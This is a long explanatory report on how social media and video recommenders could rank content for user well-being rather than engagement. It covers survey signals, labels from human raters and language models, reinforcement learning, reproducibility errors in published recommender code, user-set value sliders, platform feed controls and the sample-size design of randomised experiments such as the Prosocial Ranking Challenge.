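But Bakhshi and colleagues, also at Meta, found that answers to the same question did not significantly improve predictions of who would return the next day. Both results can be true, because a single answer about a single video may add little to what a company already knows about a person's habits, while a feed with many better matches could still give that person more reason to come back.

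### Acting only on confident predictions

Bakhshi and colleagues used a more cautious formula than a weighted average when they put their own question, about the intention to return, into a ranking. They trained a model on clear answers only, leaving out the neutral ones because these made its predictions worse. If p is the predicted probability of a positive answer, the new score is

- the old score plus α, if p is above 0.76
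- the old score minus β × (0.38 − p), if p is below 0.38
- the old score unchanged, if p is in between

The researchers chose the upper threshold so that 80% of the videos above it would get a positive answer, and the lower one so that 60% of the videos below it would get a negative answer. Suppose α is 0.05 and β is 0.5. A video with a p of 0.80 gains 0.05, one with a p of 0.50 doesn't change, and one with a p of 0.30 loses 0.04.

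This formula suits weak predictions because most videos keep their place when the prediction is uncertain. But while the penalty grows smoothly from zero, the boost applies all at once, so a video at 0.75 gets no boost and one at 0.77 gets all of it. Creators just below the upper threshold might reasonably ask why such a small difference in a prediction about their viewers matters so much.

### Human labels and language models

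Viewers may be unable to judge some things, such as whether a chemistry lesson is correct, so the operator needs labels from people who can. A classifier trained on these labels can detect good content as well as clickbait. Cunningham and colleagues note, for example, that LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice" and uses the prediction in its ranking. The Swedish public broadcaster has its editors rate every story for importance, public service value and lifespan, which is feasible because it has far fewer items than a social network.

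Labels cost money, raters disagree, and what they mean by a label changes over time. Classifiers can also learn the raters' mistakes. Jigsaw, a Google unit, built a model of "toxic" language that the *New York Times* used to sort readers' comments before a human looked at them. Stray and colleagues warn that such classifiers can misjudge what people say in ways that depend on race and gender.

Large language models can do some of this labelling faster. Pinterest trained one to judge how relevant its search results are, then used its judgments to train the search relevance system. *Improving Pinterest Search Relevance Using Large Language Models* (2024) reports a 2.18% improvement in nDCG, a measure of how close relevant results are to the top, based on human ratings. The model also worked in languages for which it had no labelled examples. But relevance to a search is easier to define than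 well-being, because the person has said what they are looking for.

*Bonsai* (2025) has a language model score social media posts against a user's written wishes. It combines these scores with engagement and recency using a weighted Borda count, which keeps widely spread scores from dominating the ranking as the parents' ratings did.

In the HERMES project's *D3.1 Validated Trustworthy RS methods for Multi-objective and multi-stakeholder setting*, Kompan, Havrila and colleagues (2026) wanted to label news articles and Reddit posts as left, right, neutral or non-political, so that a recommender could balance them. Three experts labelled a sample independently. On the news articles, agreement between pairs of experts was 0.45 to 0.58 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have overtaken, matched the experts' majority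 label on 241 of 400 Reddit posts. On the news articles, it did better when it wrote a short analysis before choosing a label.

Part of the error came from the design of the exercise. The experts could not label a post from a political forum "non-political", but the models often did. A stronger model would not remove this kind of error, nor the disagreement among the experts. When all three experts chose different labels, the researchers picked one at random, and a model can't learn to predict a random choice. If three experts can't agree on whether an article leans left, a language model's confident score mostly reflects the interpretation its prompt favours. The operator of the video app should expect more disagreement over whether a video is good for a teenager.

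GPT-4.1 was slow and closed, so for the full Reddit dataset the team chose a smaller, open model that got 234 posts right. Giving up a few points of accuracy was sensible, and a platform with billions of items would face the same choice.

### Quality signals, surveys and retention

Companies are more likely to adopt a measure if using it also helps them retain users. Participants at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop generally believed that ranking by many quality metrics, such as scores for clickbait or originality, raises retention in the long run even when it lowers engagement at first.

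| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | After three months, watch time had recovered and was above that of the comparison group |
| Facebook removed most quality terms from some users' ranking | Views up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |

Two-week tests would have wrongly favored keeping the tabloid videos at YouTube and dropping the quality terms at Facebook. Long tests are rare, though. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that most platforms don't keep any group of users on the old version for longer than a business quarter, which might have been just long enough for YouTube and much too short for Facebook. The evidence is selective, since it comes from what companies chose to publish and what employees leaked.

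The public evidence on surveys is newer. Several platforms at the workshop said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but that this depended on the survey's wording and how they measured retention. According to the 2024 paper, no clear public evidence on this was known at the time. Meta's two publications from 2026 provide some, but it is weak. In Bakhshi and colleagues' test, the margin of error on the rise in sessions per user was almost as large as the rise, so the true effect could be close to zero. Surveys can have other benefits. When Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicted "worth your time" answers in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test.

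Pinterest also argues publicly for such signals on grounds other than retention. In Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*, two Pinterest staff members recall their chief executive comparing some content to a car crash: people can't look away, but asking them whether they wanted to see another would give a different impression.

The operator can't determine λ from retention, even if retention is its only goal. Learning the best weights from experiments would take many large, long tests, so the operator could try only a few of the possible combinations. Past data are plentiful, but people who comment a lot differ from other users in ways that also affect whether they come back. Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no consensus on how to solve this. Workshop participants had a rule of thumb that actions showing more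 effort or intent, such as a long comment or a bookmark, predict future use better than a like does.

### Optimising for later

So far every technique has scored a video by what happens at once or soon after. Reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the rewards that follow its actions, can take later effects into account. *MORL-A2C* (2026), a paper on recommending healthier food, explains that the method suits recommendations because it can model effects that are delayed or that build on each other. The software tries to maximise the expected total of

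r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. Suppose a comedy clip brings a reward of 1 tonight and nothing later, while a guitar tutorial brings 0.5 tonight and 0.3 on each of the next five evenings because the girl practises. With γ = 0.9 the tutorial is worth about 1.61 and wins. With γ = 0.5 it is worth about 0.79 and loses. Choosing γ is therefore a judgement about how to weigh tonight against next week, and the girl and her parents may disagree about it.

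The reward, r, is the difficult part. If r is watch time, the software will learn to increase watch time in the long run, perhaps by building a habit. If r is well-being, the operator has to survey the same people again later, and a measure that takes a month to change allows at most twelve successive rounds of learning a year. A user may also have seen thousands of videos in that month, so it is hard to tell which ones caused any change. Platforms therefore use faster measures as proxies, such as Pinterest's surveys on inspiration, though the Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that long tests are still needed to check that they work.

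With several objectives, each reward becomes a list of numbers, which the software usually adds up using fixed weights, as in the λ formula. One could instead compute the best policy for every possible set of weights and let people choose among them, but *MORL-A2C* notes that this is typically infeasible for large catalogues.

Past data can give an early estimate of how a new ranking would do without showing it to anyone. Suppose the old feed showed the guitar tutorial one time in 50 and the new one would show it one time in five. Each recorded evening with the tutorial then counts ten times. This estimate is right on average, but a few unusual evenings can dominate it. Other estimators are steadier but need settings that researchers had no good way to choose. Kompan and colleagues report a way to choose between estimators by checking each on data held back from it, and say this beat earlier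 methods across nine datasets. None of these methods can estimate the effect of a video that the old feed never showed.

### Errors that spread through shared code

HERMES found a good reason to be careful when using published research to build a recommender that serves several goals, even though the code is often free to download. In 2022, Stamenković and colleagues published SMORL, which adds reinforcement learning to an ordinary model for predicting the next item a person will choose. It rewards the model for accuracy, diversity and novelty during training, and three weights are supposed to control how much each goal counts.

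Kompan and colleagues found a major error in the code, which gave the accuracy reward to every action instead of only the correct one. The data also included sequences containing only filler, which distorted the tests. After fixing both problems, the team tried six combinations of weights, but the results did not change systematically. Raising the weight on diversity, for example, did not reliably make recommendations more diverse. The overall strength of the reinforcement learning relative to the ordinary training mattered more.

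The original method of testing had made the results look better than they were. Models improve on different goals at different stages of training, so judging a model only at its most accurate stage can give a misleading picture of diversity. Kompan and colleagues instead followed all the goals throughout training. They also tried a much simpler rule with ordinary models, accepting any version with at least 95% of the best accuracy and choosing the most diverse one. This rule, which sets a minimum accuracy for whole models instead of single videos, gave considerably more diversity for a small loss of accuracy and brought the ordinary models close to the complicated method.

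Gavornik, Marcincinova and Havrila (2025), in *Open Artifacts, Closed Research*, trace how such errors spread through a line of five publications on multi-objective recommenders. They distinguish reproducing a result (running the original code again) from replicating it (rebuilding the method independently). Rerunning faulty code gives the same faulty answer, so agreement between papers can look like confirmation. At least two of the five publications set out to check earlier work. SMORL is still used as a baseline, though beating it proves little if it is faulty. *Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Diverse and Novel Recommendations* (2025), for example, tests its approach against SMORL with all three weights set to 1.

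HERMES examined one family of methods on shopping data, so its findings don't show that the ranking systems of large platforms have the same fault. Other checks of academic recommenders have also found problems. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) tested five models, published at leading venues, that try to infer what a user intends. The researchers could not reproduce the published results for two of them using the original code and published settings, and at least one traditional model consistently beat each of the five. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) cites one study in which simple methods outperformed 11 of 12 neural recommenders, and another that found results change materially depending on whose version of a baseline researchers download.

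Before trusting a weight, the video app's engineers should run a simple test: set it to zero, then to a very large value, and check that the feeds change in the direction the weight's name implies. They should also compare any elaborate method with a plain weighted sum or a floor. A parent could do this check by hand for videos X, Y and Z, but when the measure is used in training a neural network, parents and teenagers have to rely on the operator to run the test and publish the result.

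## Letting users set the values themselves

An operator could let each user set their own weights instead of choosing one set for everybody. A teenager who cares about learning and one who cares about laughing would then get different feeds, and nobody would have to agree on what well-being is. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2026), Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues tested a version of this on people's own X feeds, using a list of values from psychology.

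### Nineteen values in a circle

The list comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. He treats values as broad standards of good and bad that people apply across situations, unlike attitudes, which depend more on context. The current version of his theory arranges 19 values in a circle, where neighbouring values share a motive and opposite ones tend to conflict. The table uses the plainer names that the researchers showed to users.

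| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Independent thoughts, independent actions, novelty, pleasure | Conservation |
| Conservation | Personal security, societal security, tradition, lawfulness, respect, humility | Openness to change |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power, wealth, reputation | Self-transcendence |
| Self-transcendence | Caring, responsibility, equality, connection to nature, tolerance | Self-enhancement |

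Pleasure, reputation and humility each lie on the border between two groups. According to Schwartz, people in all cultures recognise these values but rank them differently. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues chose his theory because a feed that promotes some values has to demote others, and an earlier library of values for social media didn't record which ones conflict.

Well-being is not on the list. A user who wants more of it has to work out which of the 19 values would help.

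### From sliders to a feed

To rank posts by value, software first has to detect the values in them. The researchers gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the definitions of all 19 values, two examples they had labelled by hand, and the text, images and links of each post. The model rated each post on every value from 0 to 6, where 6 means the post strongly supports it.

They checked these labels against about 4,500 posts that at least four people each had rated for an earlier study. On average, the model's label was 0.95 points from the raters' average, while a single rater was 1.07 points from the average of the others. People did better than the model on only three values (novelty, pleasure and achievement), and by 0.21 points at most. The model is about as good as one more human rater, but an error of almost a point is not small when most posts express none of a given value. People disagree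 with each other by about as much, so part of the error comes from the concepts rather than the software.

The user then gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the score of post i is

score(i) = Σₖ wₖ × vᵢₖ

where vᵢₖ is the model's rating of value k in that post and wₖ is the user's weight for it. This is the same kind of weighted sum that X uses, with values in place of predicted clicks and replies. If two posts tie, they stay in the order that X gave them.

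Suppose the video app offers such sliders, and the seventeen-year-old sets achievement to 1 and pleasure to −0.5 because she wants to get better at something.

| Video | Achievement | Pleasure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy clip | 0 | 6 | −3 |
| Guitar tutorial | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A nineteen-year-old boasts about his first million | 6 | 1 | 5.5 |

The comedy drops to the bottom, but the boast ranks above the guitar tutorial because none of the 19 sliders is about guitars. The rating scale also gives a post that attacks tradition a 0 for tradition, the same as a post about cats. Someone who sets that slider to −1 will therefore see fewer posts that praise tradition, but no more posts that criticise it.

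### Recognising one's own feed

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments with American users of X. In the first, in March 2025, 141 people filled in Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire about their values. A browser extension collected posts from each person's "For You" feed, about 270 for each of four rounds. In each round, participants saw two unlabelled feeds of twenty posts side by side. One was in X's order, and the other was ranked by a single value the person had rated highly. The researchers named the value and asked which feed contained more of it.

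Participants chose correctly 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. About 37% were right in all four rounds, compared with 6% for guessing. Some values were much easier to recognise than others. Participants recognised feeds ranked by caring in 89.7% of rounds, but recognised feeds ranked by respect, which the researchers defined as not upsetting or harming others, in only 47.1%.

In the second experiment, in July 2025, 250 people used the sliders. Everyone saw all 19, but their group determined whether they could move at most one, two, three, four, five or all of them. They adjusted the sliders while watching their feed change, then tried to pick out the feed with their settings in each of four new pairs.

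| Test | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| First experiment, one value at full weight | 76.1% |
| Second experiment, everyone | 63.4% |
| People who moved one slider | 72.6% |
| People who moved more than one | 61.5% |

Accuracy fell when people moved a second slider but didn't fall much further after that. The researchers looked for this drop only after seeing the data, although a pilot study had shown the same pattern.

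These percentages overstate how often people recognised their feed, because guessing gets half the answers right. If people guess whenever they don't recognise their feed, the 61.5% accuracy of those who set several values means that they recognised it 23% of the time, compared with 45% for those who moved one slider. Most people who set several values would therefore be unable to tell whether the app had followed their instructions, and would have to trust the operator, much as they do now.

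The experiments also didn't test whether people preferred the new feeds. Participants used the sliders in a single session, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues say that only a longer study could show whether people would choose such a feed over the usual one.

### What people chose

Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, their slider settings correlated modestly with their answers to the values questionnaire, at 0.39 on average. The correlation may be stronger than it would be in ordinary use, because participants had answered 57 questions about their values just before they saw the sliders.

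Thirteen other people, recruited through university mailing lists, thought aloud while they used the sliders, and their comments help explain the gap. Several looked for a value that would bring up topics they had in mind. One raised the achievement slider to get posts about AI and also got posts about a motivational speaker, whom the participant liked. Another cared about nature but lowered its slider, because on Twitter "people are just going to amplify the worst part of it". A setting can therefore reflect someone's opinion of the platform as much as their values in life.

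X's own ranking contained far more pleasure and novelty than any other value. The participants' settings raised self-transcendence values, such as caring and equality, much more than self-enhancement values, such as wealth and power. This is some evidence that people who control their own feeds won't fill them with selfish content, though the questionnaire may have encouraged high-minded choices here too.

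The researchers compared the new feeds with X's using Kendall's τ. This is the share of pairs of posts that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Across 188 feeds the average was 0.06, which means the two rankings agreed on about 53% of pairs. Individual feeds ranged from −0.57 to 0.67.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see, but a τ of about zero isn't enough to show that, since sorting the posts alphabetically would give about the same result. X had also already selected every post based on engagement, which may have removed much of what these people cared about least. In a follow-up test, people who could move all the sliders recognised their feed 69.4% of the time when the alternative was a random shuffle, and 61.0% when it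 was X's ranking. This hints that X's ranking already reflects users' values a little, but the group had only 37 people.

### Whether ordinary recommendations already reflect values

Doting (2026) reached a similar conclusion about books in a Delft master's thesis, *On the Same Page?*. Doting asked whether ordinary recommenders pick up people's values without sliders. They plausibly do, because values influence what people read, and recommenders learn from those choices.

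Doting used data from Goodreads, a site where readers review books, and a dictionary that links more than a thousand English words to Schwartz's values. Counting these words in a reader's reviews gave a profile of the reader, and counting them in the descriptions of recommended books gave a profile of the recommendations. Doting then measured how similarly the two profiles ranked the values. The match was weak but positive for standard recommenders, and stronger when the recommender also received the reader's profile.

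A τ from this thesis can't be compared directly with the 0.06 from X, because Doting compared rankings of values and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared rankings of posts. Word counts are also a rough measure. Someone who reviews war novels will write about power and security because the books are about them, whatever the reviewer thinks is important, so part of the match could come from genre. The improvement is less surprising than it sounds, because Doting used the same dictionary to supply the extra information and to evaluate the result.

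Even so, both studies suggest that behaviour provides weak evidence of people's values. An operator could use this evidence as a starting point for users who never set anything, but it is too weak to replace asking them.

### The controls on offer in 2026

The new controls on large platforms mostly concern topics, and none of these platforms offers sliders for Schwartz's values. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" shows people a list of interests inferred from their activity and lets them add or remove items. Social Media Today reported that Instagram first tested it on Reels in October 2025, extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and then announced it for the main feed. According to an explanation from Instagram carried by Civic Tech Field Guide, this has become possible because language models can now describe clusters of similar content in words, whereas ranking systems have long stored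 interests as coordinates that nobody could read.

In October 2026 Facebook went further and let people type what they want to see, in both its main feed and Reels. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reported that the app may also ask follow-up questions when someone marks a post as interesting or not. Threads, another Meta app, has had a similar feature since February. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) explains that users write "Dear Algo" and a request in a public post, which adjusts their feed for three days. Other people can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* points out that Meta's examples, such as more posts during a live basketball game, reflect momentary interests rather than long-term preferences.

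Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets people choose between ranking algorithms. Users can subscribe to feeds that others have built, or build their own with tools such as SkyFeed and Graze.

| Control | What the user decides | Who decides the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Value sliders (experiment) | The weight of 19 values | X, which chose the posts and the order of ties |
| Your Algorithm (Instagram, Facebook) | Topics to see more or less of | Meta |
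| Dear Algo (Threads) | A request that lasts three days | Meta |
| Custom feeds (Bluesky) | Which feed to use, or how to build one | The author of the feed |

Choosing topics is different from setting values. The seventeen-year-old could ask Facebook for guitar lessons, which is simpler than guessing which slider will bring them up. But if she only wants to stop watching after half an hour, removing comedy from her interests would be too drastic. Platforms offer separate tools for such limits. Meta's *User Control* lists a reminder that appears after a chosen amount of time and a sleep mode that silences notifications at night. These tools come closer to what parents and teenagers meant by well-being, but they don't change which videos rank first.

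Users could eventually express both in plain language. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest this as an alternative to sliders because people could state conditions, such as wanting to see a certain value only in political posts. A teenager might write that she wants comedy at the weekend and guitar on school nights. Whether a platform can follow such a request reliably needs to be tested.

### When behaviour contradicts the instruction

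The girl asks for guitar lessons on Sunday and then watches comedy all week, so the app has two kinds of evidence that conflict. Platforms have known about such conflicts for years. In 2022, Meta noted that some users like a post and then ask to see less of the same kind.

Meta combines Facebook users' written instructions with its existing signals, though recommendations can change within the same session, according to Trattner (2026) in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?* When someone adds an interest, the system gives it extra weight for a limited period, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*.

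If an app acts on a user's request for only a limited time, the request can lapse without anyone noticing. In the ranking formula example, the comedy clip has a predicted engagement of 0.60 and the guitar tutorial 0.45. Adding 0.20 to guitar lessons for two weeks after the girl asks for them puts the tutorial ahead, 0.65 to 0.60. If she is usually too tired to click on it, the comedy returns to the top when the boost ends, although she never withdrew her request. If she does watch the lessons, her new behaviour may keep them at the top. A temporary boost therefore works for people who need only an introduction to something, but not for people who want help resisting a habit.

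Whether a recommender should give more weight to the girl's instructions or her swipes depends partly on which of her inconsistent preferences count as hers. An instruction is more deliberate than a swipe, but people also ask for things they only wish they wanted, like the film that sat unwatched for four months. Trattner, who studies news recommenders, proposes that "show less" can remain one signal among many. But if someone explicitly removes or pauses a topic, it should stay out of the feed for the stated time, even if that person reads one related article. Trattner gives the example of someone who spends two weeks reading about an illness because a friend is being tested for it. The feed may keep showing articles about the illness after the friend gets good news.

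This is a sensible division, and an outsider could test it by removing a topic, behaving as before and counting how often the topic returns. Existing tools don't all work this way. TikTok says its topic controls don't eliminate a subject. Instagram lets people reset their recommendations, but it then starts personalising from their behaviour again, so someone whose habits haven't changed could end up with much the same feed.

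European law requires less than Trattner wants. Under Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer an option that isn't based on profiling. Neither article gives users a general right to a full reset. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on minors recommend permanent resets and feedback with lasting effects, but the guidelines are voluntary.

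### How many people use controls

Most available figures are a few years old and predate the plain-language tools. Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop where most platforms said that at most a few percent of their users used any control over ranking other than following accounts. Research on Twitter in 2022 put the share of users who opted out of the algorithmic feed at between 1% and 10%. According to internal Meta documents quoted in a court case, young users rarely change their settings and find it "overwhelming" to adjust their notifications.

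The same case shows how much the default matters. When people had to switch on an option to hide the number of likes, 0.72% did so. When the counts were hidden by default, 35% left them hidden, a share almost fifty times as large. This also implies that about two thirds switched the counts back on, so people will use a control when they notice a change and dislike it. But when a feed drifts slowly towards comedy, there is no sudden change for them to notice.

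Most users therefore get the values chosen by whoever sets the default. The operator still needs a common definition of well-being for everyone who leaves the sliders alone, though the proposal was supposed to remove the need to choose one. Trattner accepts that better controls can't replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings.

Defenders of user control reply that low use may reflect bad design, since one platform increased participation as much as tenfold by making its controls easier to find or prompting people to use them. They also argue that typing what you want is easier than searching through menus, although Cunningham and colleagues' participants doubted that people who won't press a button will write whole sentences. Choosing a ready-made feed from someone they trust takes users even less effort, and suits those who don't know how to set 19 weights.

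Feedback from the few people who use controls can also improve recommendations for everyone else. In 2022 Facebook trained a model on quick negative feedback, such as closing a post, and used it in ranking. Positive answers to the "worth your time" survey rose by 3.3%, and the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8% to 10%. However, the small group who give feedback may not want the same things as the majority who don't.

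### People without a slider

Even if every user set every slider, other stakeholders would have no controls of their own. A parent writing in The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, describes visiting a son's YouTube page, with his permission, and choosing "Don't recommend channel" on objectionable videos one at a time. The parent would much prefer a menu of recommenders, perhaps including one run by a chess channel the boy likes. Custom feeds could supply such a menu, but someone would still have to decide whether the parent or the child chooses from it, and the answer is probably different for an eight-year-old and a seventeen-year-old.

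Creators are in a weaker position. If thousands of teenagers lower the pleasure slider, comedians on the video app lose viewers without having done anything wrong. Arguably, no creator is entitled to an audience, and losing viewers through the viewers' own considered choices is fairer than losing them to a secret change in the formula. But the loss also depends on how a language model rates each video, and creators can't correct those ratings. People who never use the app can't influence it at all.

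Users can also influence what other people see through their own controls, because platforms use feedback from these controls to rank posts for everybody. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study of Twitter users who reported or dismissed posts to help their own account or a cause. Some platforms limit how much this feedback counts, or give users trust scores to identify organised campaigns.

### Values that concern other people's feeds

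The sliders promote content that expresses a value, which is different from acting on that value. A user who cares about equality can fill her feed with posts in favour of it, but that won't get new musicians more listeners. The difference is largest for goals that depend on everybody's feeds, such as fair reach for creators or an election in which voters have heard the same basic facts. A parent who wants a whole class to get enough sleep has the same problem, because a child gains less from a quiet feed if her friends are all online at midnight.

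Personal control can even work against shared goals. If people turn down tolerance and turn up only the values they already hold, they may never see how others think. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this risk seriously, but they also point out that central control, with a single rule for everyone, serves some people badly. Some want to avoid misinformation completely, while others want to see what their relatives are reading so that they can talk to them about it. Members of minorities who quote the abuse they receive have had their posts mistaken for hate speech.

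The proposed compromise is to limit how far each person can move a value. An algorithm might keep every feed within a certain range of the whole population's feeds. If the lower limit were the 10th percentile, someone who set tolerance to −1 would still see about as much of it as a user at that percentile. The algorithm could also add posts that go against a person's values but that people with different views appreciate, as bridging does. Either safeguard would still require a collective rule about which values to protect and how strictly. People could set their sliders differently within those limits, and a panel may find it easier to agree on a range than on one set of weights for every user.

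## Testing whether people are better off

An operator can confirm the same day that a slider or a new weight has changed what people see, but finding out whether anybody is better off takes much longer. Suppose the video app has begun to rank partly by predicted survey answers. If its users report higher well-being in July than in May, the reason may be that school has finished. If people who chose the new ranking are happier than people who kept the old one, they may already have been more careful with their time. A randomised experiment avoids both problems because it assigns the rankings by chance and compares the groups over the same period.

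### Designing the experiment

Random assignment makes two large groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured. They stay alike only if the operator surveys everyone it assigned, including people who stop using the app.

The operator should also write down which outcomes it will test before it sees any data. Suppose it tests ten unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level, and the new ranking affects none of them. At least one will still look significant about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and an operator that chooses its outcome afterwards can report only that one. Researchers guard against this by preregistering their outcomes and analysis in a public registry.

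The main outcome should come from a user-level survey, because people can like every video they watch and still regret the time they spent watching. The test should also run for months, since early results can be misleading, as they were when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos. The operator should name in advance the groups whose results it will report separately, including at least teenagers and adults for this app.

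Users also affect each other. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, points out that changing a feed alters how people interact as well as what they see. A calmer feed may help a teenager less while her friends still have the old one, so an experiment that randomises individuals could miss much of the benefit. The operator could randomise whole school classes instead, but would need a larger sample.

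### How many people it takes

To compare two groups of equal size, the operator needs roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people in each group, where d is the true effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level. The 0.84 comes from a power of 80%, which means that the experiment would detect a real effect of size d four times out of five.

An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would move a typical person from the 50th to the 54th percentile of well-being. An effect of 0.03 would move that person only to the 51st, but it could still matter across a billion users. Halving the size of an effect quadruples the number of people needed to detect it.

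| True effect (standard deviations) | People per group | People per group with a baseline survey |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 800 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 3,200 |
| 0.03 | 17,400 | 8,900 |

The last column shows that surveying people before the experiment too reduces the number of participants needed. Much of the variation in well-being comes from differences in how happy people already were. If answers before and after the experiment correlate at r, adjusting for the earlier answers multiplies the required number of participants by 1 − r². The table assumes a correlation of 0.7, which cuts the number by about half. Adjusting for other information, such as age or income, can help in the same way.

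Dropout and clustering increase the number of participants a trial needs. If only 40% of participants answer the final survey, the operator has to start with two and a half times as many. If it randomises whole school classes of 25, and the well-being of classmates correlates at just 0.05, it needs 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2 times as many as if it randomised students individually.

### Five rankings on three platforms

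*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested new rankings on real feeds without the platforms' cooperation. The researchers held a competition for ranking algorithms that might improve relations between political opponents. Judges helped choose three entries, and the researchers added two rankings of their own. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted roughly the first 50 posts whenever they opened Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer. A server then reordered, removed or added posts. The control group's posts went through the same server with the same half-second delay, so a slower feed couldn't explain any difference between the groups.

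The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, around the US presidential election. The five rankings were:

- Uprank Bridging, which moved up posts and comments that software scored as compassionate, curious or well reasoned.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, which also moved down insults, fearmongering and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes, which replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that go against party stereotypes, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration.
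- Diverse Approval, which replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable.
- Add News, which inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the posts a person saw each day.

The first four were designed to reduce polarisation and the last to increase knowledge of the news. None was designed to improve well-being, but *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024) registered it as one of ten primary outcomes before the first ranking went live. The paper later merged two of the ten, both about experiences on the platforms, because their questions came from the same instrument.

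Stray and colleagues give the sample as 9,386 people, but the six groups add up to 9,709, with 2,729 in the control group and 6,980 in the others. The larger total includes everyone who kept the extension for at least a week and supplied data on their behaviour, while the smaller one leaves out those who didn't complete the first survey. The supplement also gives the larger total as 9,701 in one place, without explaining the difference.

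For well-being, the effective sample was even smaller. The analysis compares the change in each person's answers with the change in the control group, so a person who answered only once adds nothing to the estimate. About 53% of participants, or roughly 5,000 people, completed at least one later survey. The registered plan allowed for up to 12,000 at the end, but the final survey drew 3,739 responses. The team had to contact more than 250,000 people to recruit this many and spent over $400,000, mostly on finding participants.

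### What changed and what didn't

The main measure was affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The table shows each ranking's effect in standard deviations, with significant results (p < 0.05) in bold.

| Ranking | People assigned | Polarisation | Experiences on the platforms | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | 1,312 | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
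| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | 1,400 | **−0.042** | −0.016 | +0.003 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | 1,391 | −0.020 | **−0.064** | +0.013 |
| Diverse Approval | 1,433 | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| Add News | 1,444 | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | −0.016 |
| All five together | 6,980 | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | −0.003 |

The researchers measured well-being with the WHO-5. Participants reported how often in the past two weeks they had woken up rested, had felt "cheerful and in good spirits", "calm and relaxed" and "active and vigorous", and had found daily life full of things that interested them. The pooled effect was −0.003 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.019, for a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to +0.03. The experiment therefore found no effect on well-being. An average gain or loss much larger than 0.04 standard deviations is unlikely, but the experiment could have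 missed a smaller one.

Polarisation fell slightly. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 points, from about 40. This change is not statistically significant at the 5% level by itself, but the change in a broader index, which also covers how comfortable people are with friends from each party, is. Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5 points with the long-term rise in American polarisation of about 0.6 points a year, which means the change would undo two and a half years of that rise, but the comparison makes the result sound firmer than it is.

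People's reported experiences got slightly worse. This index was based on whether people said they had recently felt a meaningful connection or learned something useful on each platform, and whether they had seen something that affected them negatively or that was bad for the world. Because there were ten planned outcomes, a cautious reader might require a p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05. The decline in reported experiences meets that threshold, but the fall in polarisation, with a p-value of about 0.02, doesn't. The paper's title mentions only polarisation and engagement, although the evidence that experiences got worse is stronger than the evidence that polarisation fell.

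The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that news can be upsetting, and that Challenging Stereotypes may have removed posts people valued. It adds that the team had no real cycle of testing the rankings on users first. Platforms normally do this testing, so their versions might be more pleasant to use.

The pooled rankings reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but increased it by 0.32 on X. Diverse Approval, however, reduced time on X by half a minute. The team doesn't know why the platforms differed. The results show that a ranking built for a social purpose doesn't necessarily reduce use, at least on X. But the extra time on X isn't good evidence of well-being, since people reported worse experiences over the same period.

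The experiment found no effect on empathy with political opponents, support for partisan violence or, on average, knowledge of the news. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 0.06 standard deviations.

### Experiments with shorter or different tests

In the 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram, neither chronological feeds nor less content from like-minded sources detectably changed polarisation. These results made many people doubt that rankings affect attitudes at all, but the experiments tested only particular alternatives. A chronological feed removes the algorithm without selecting for anything better, and more content from the other side can include more insults.

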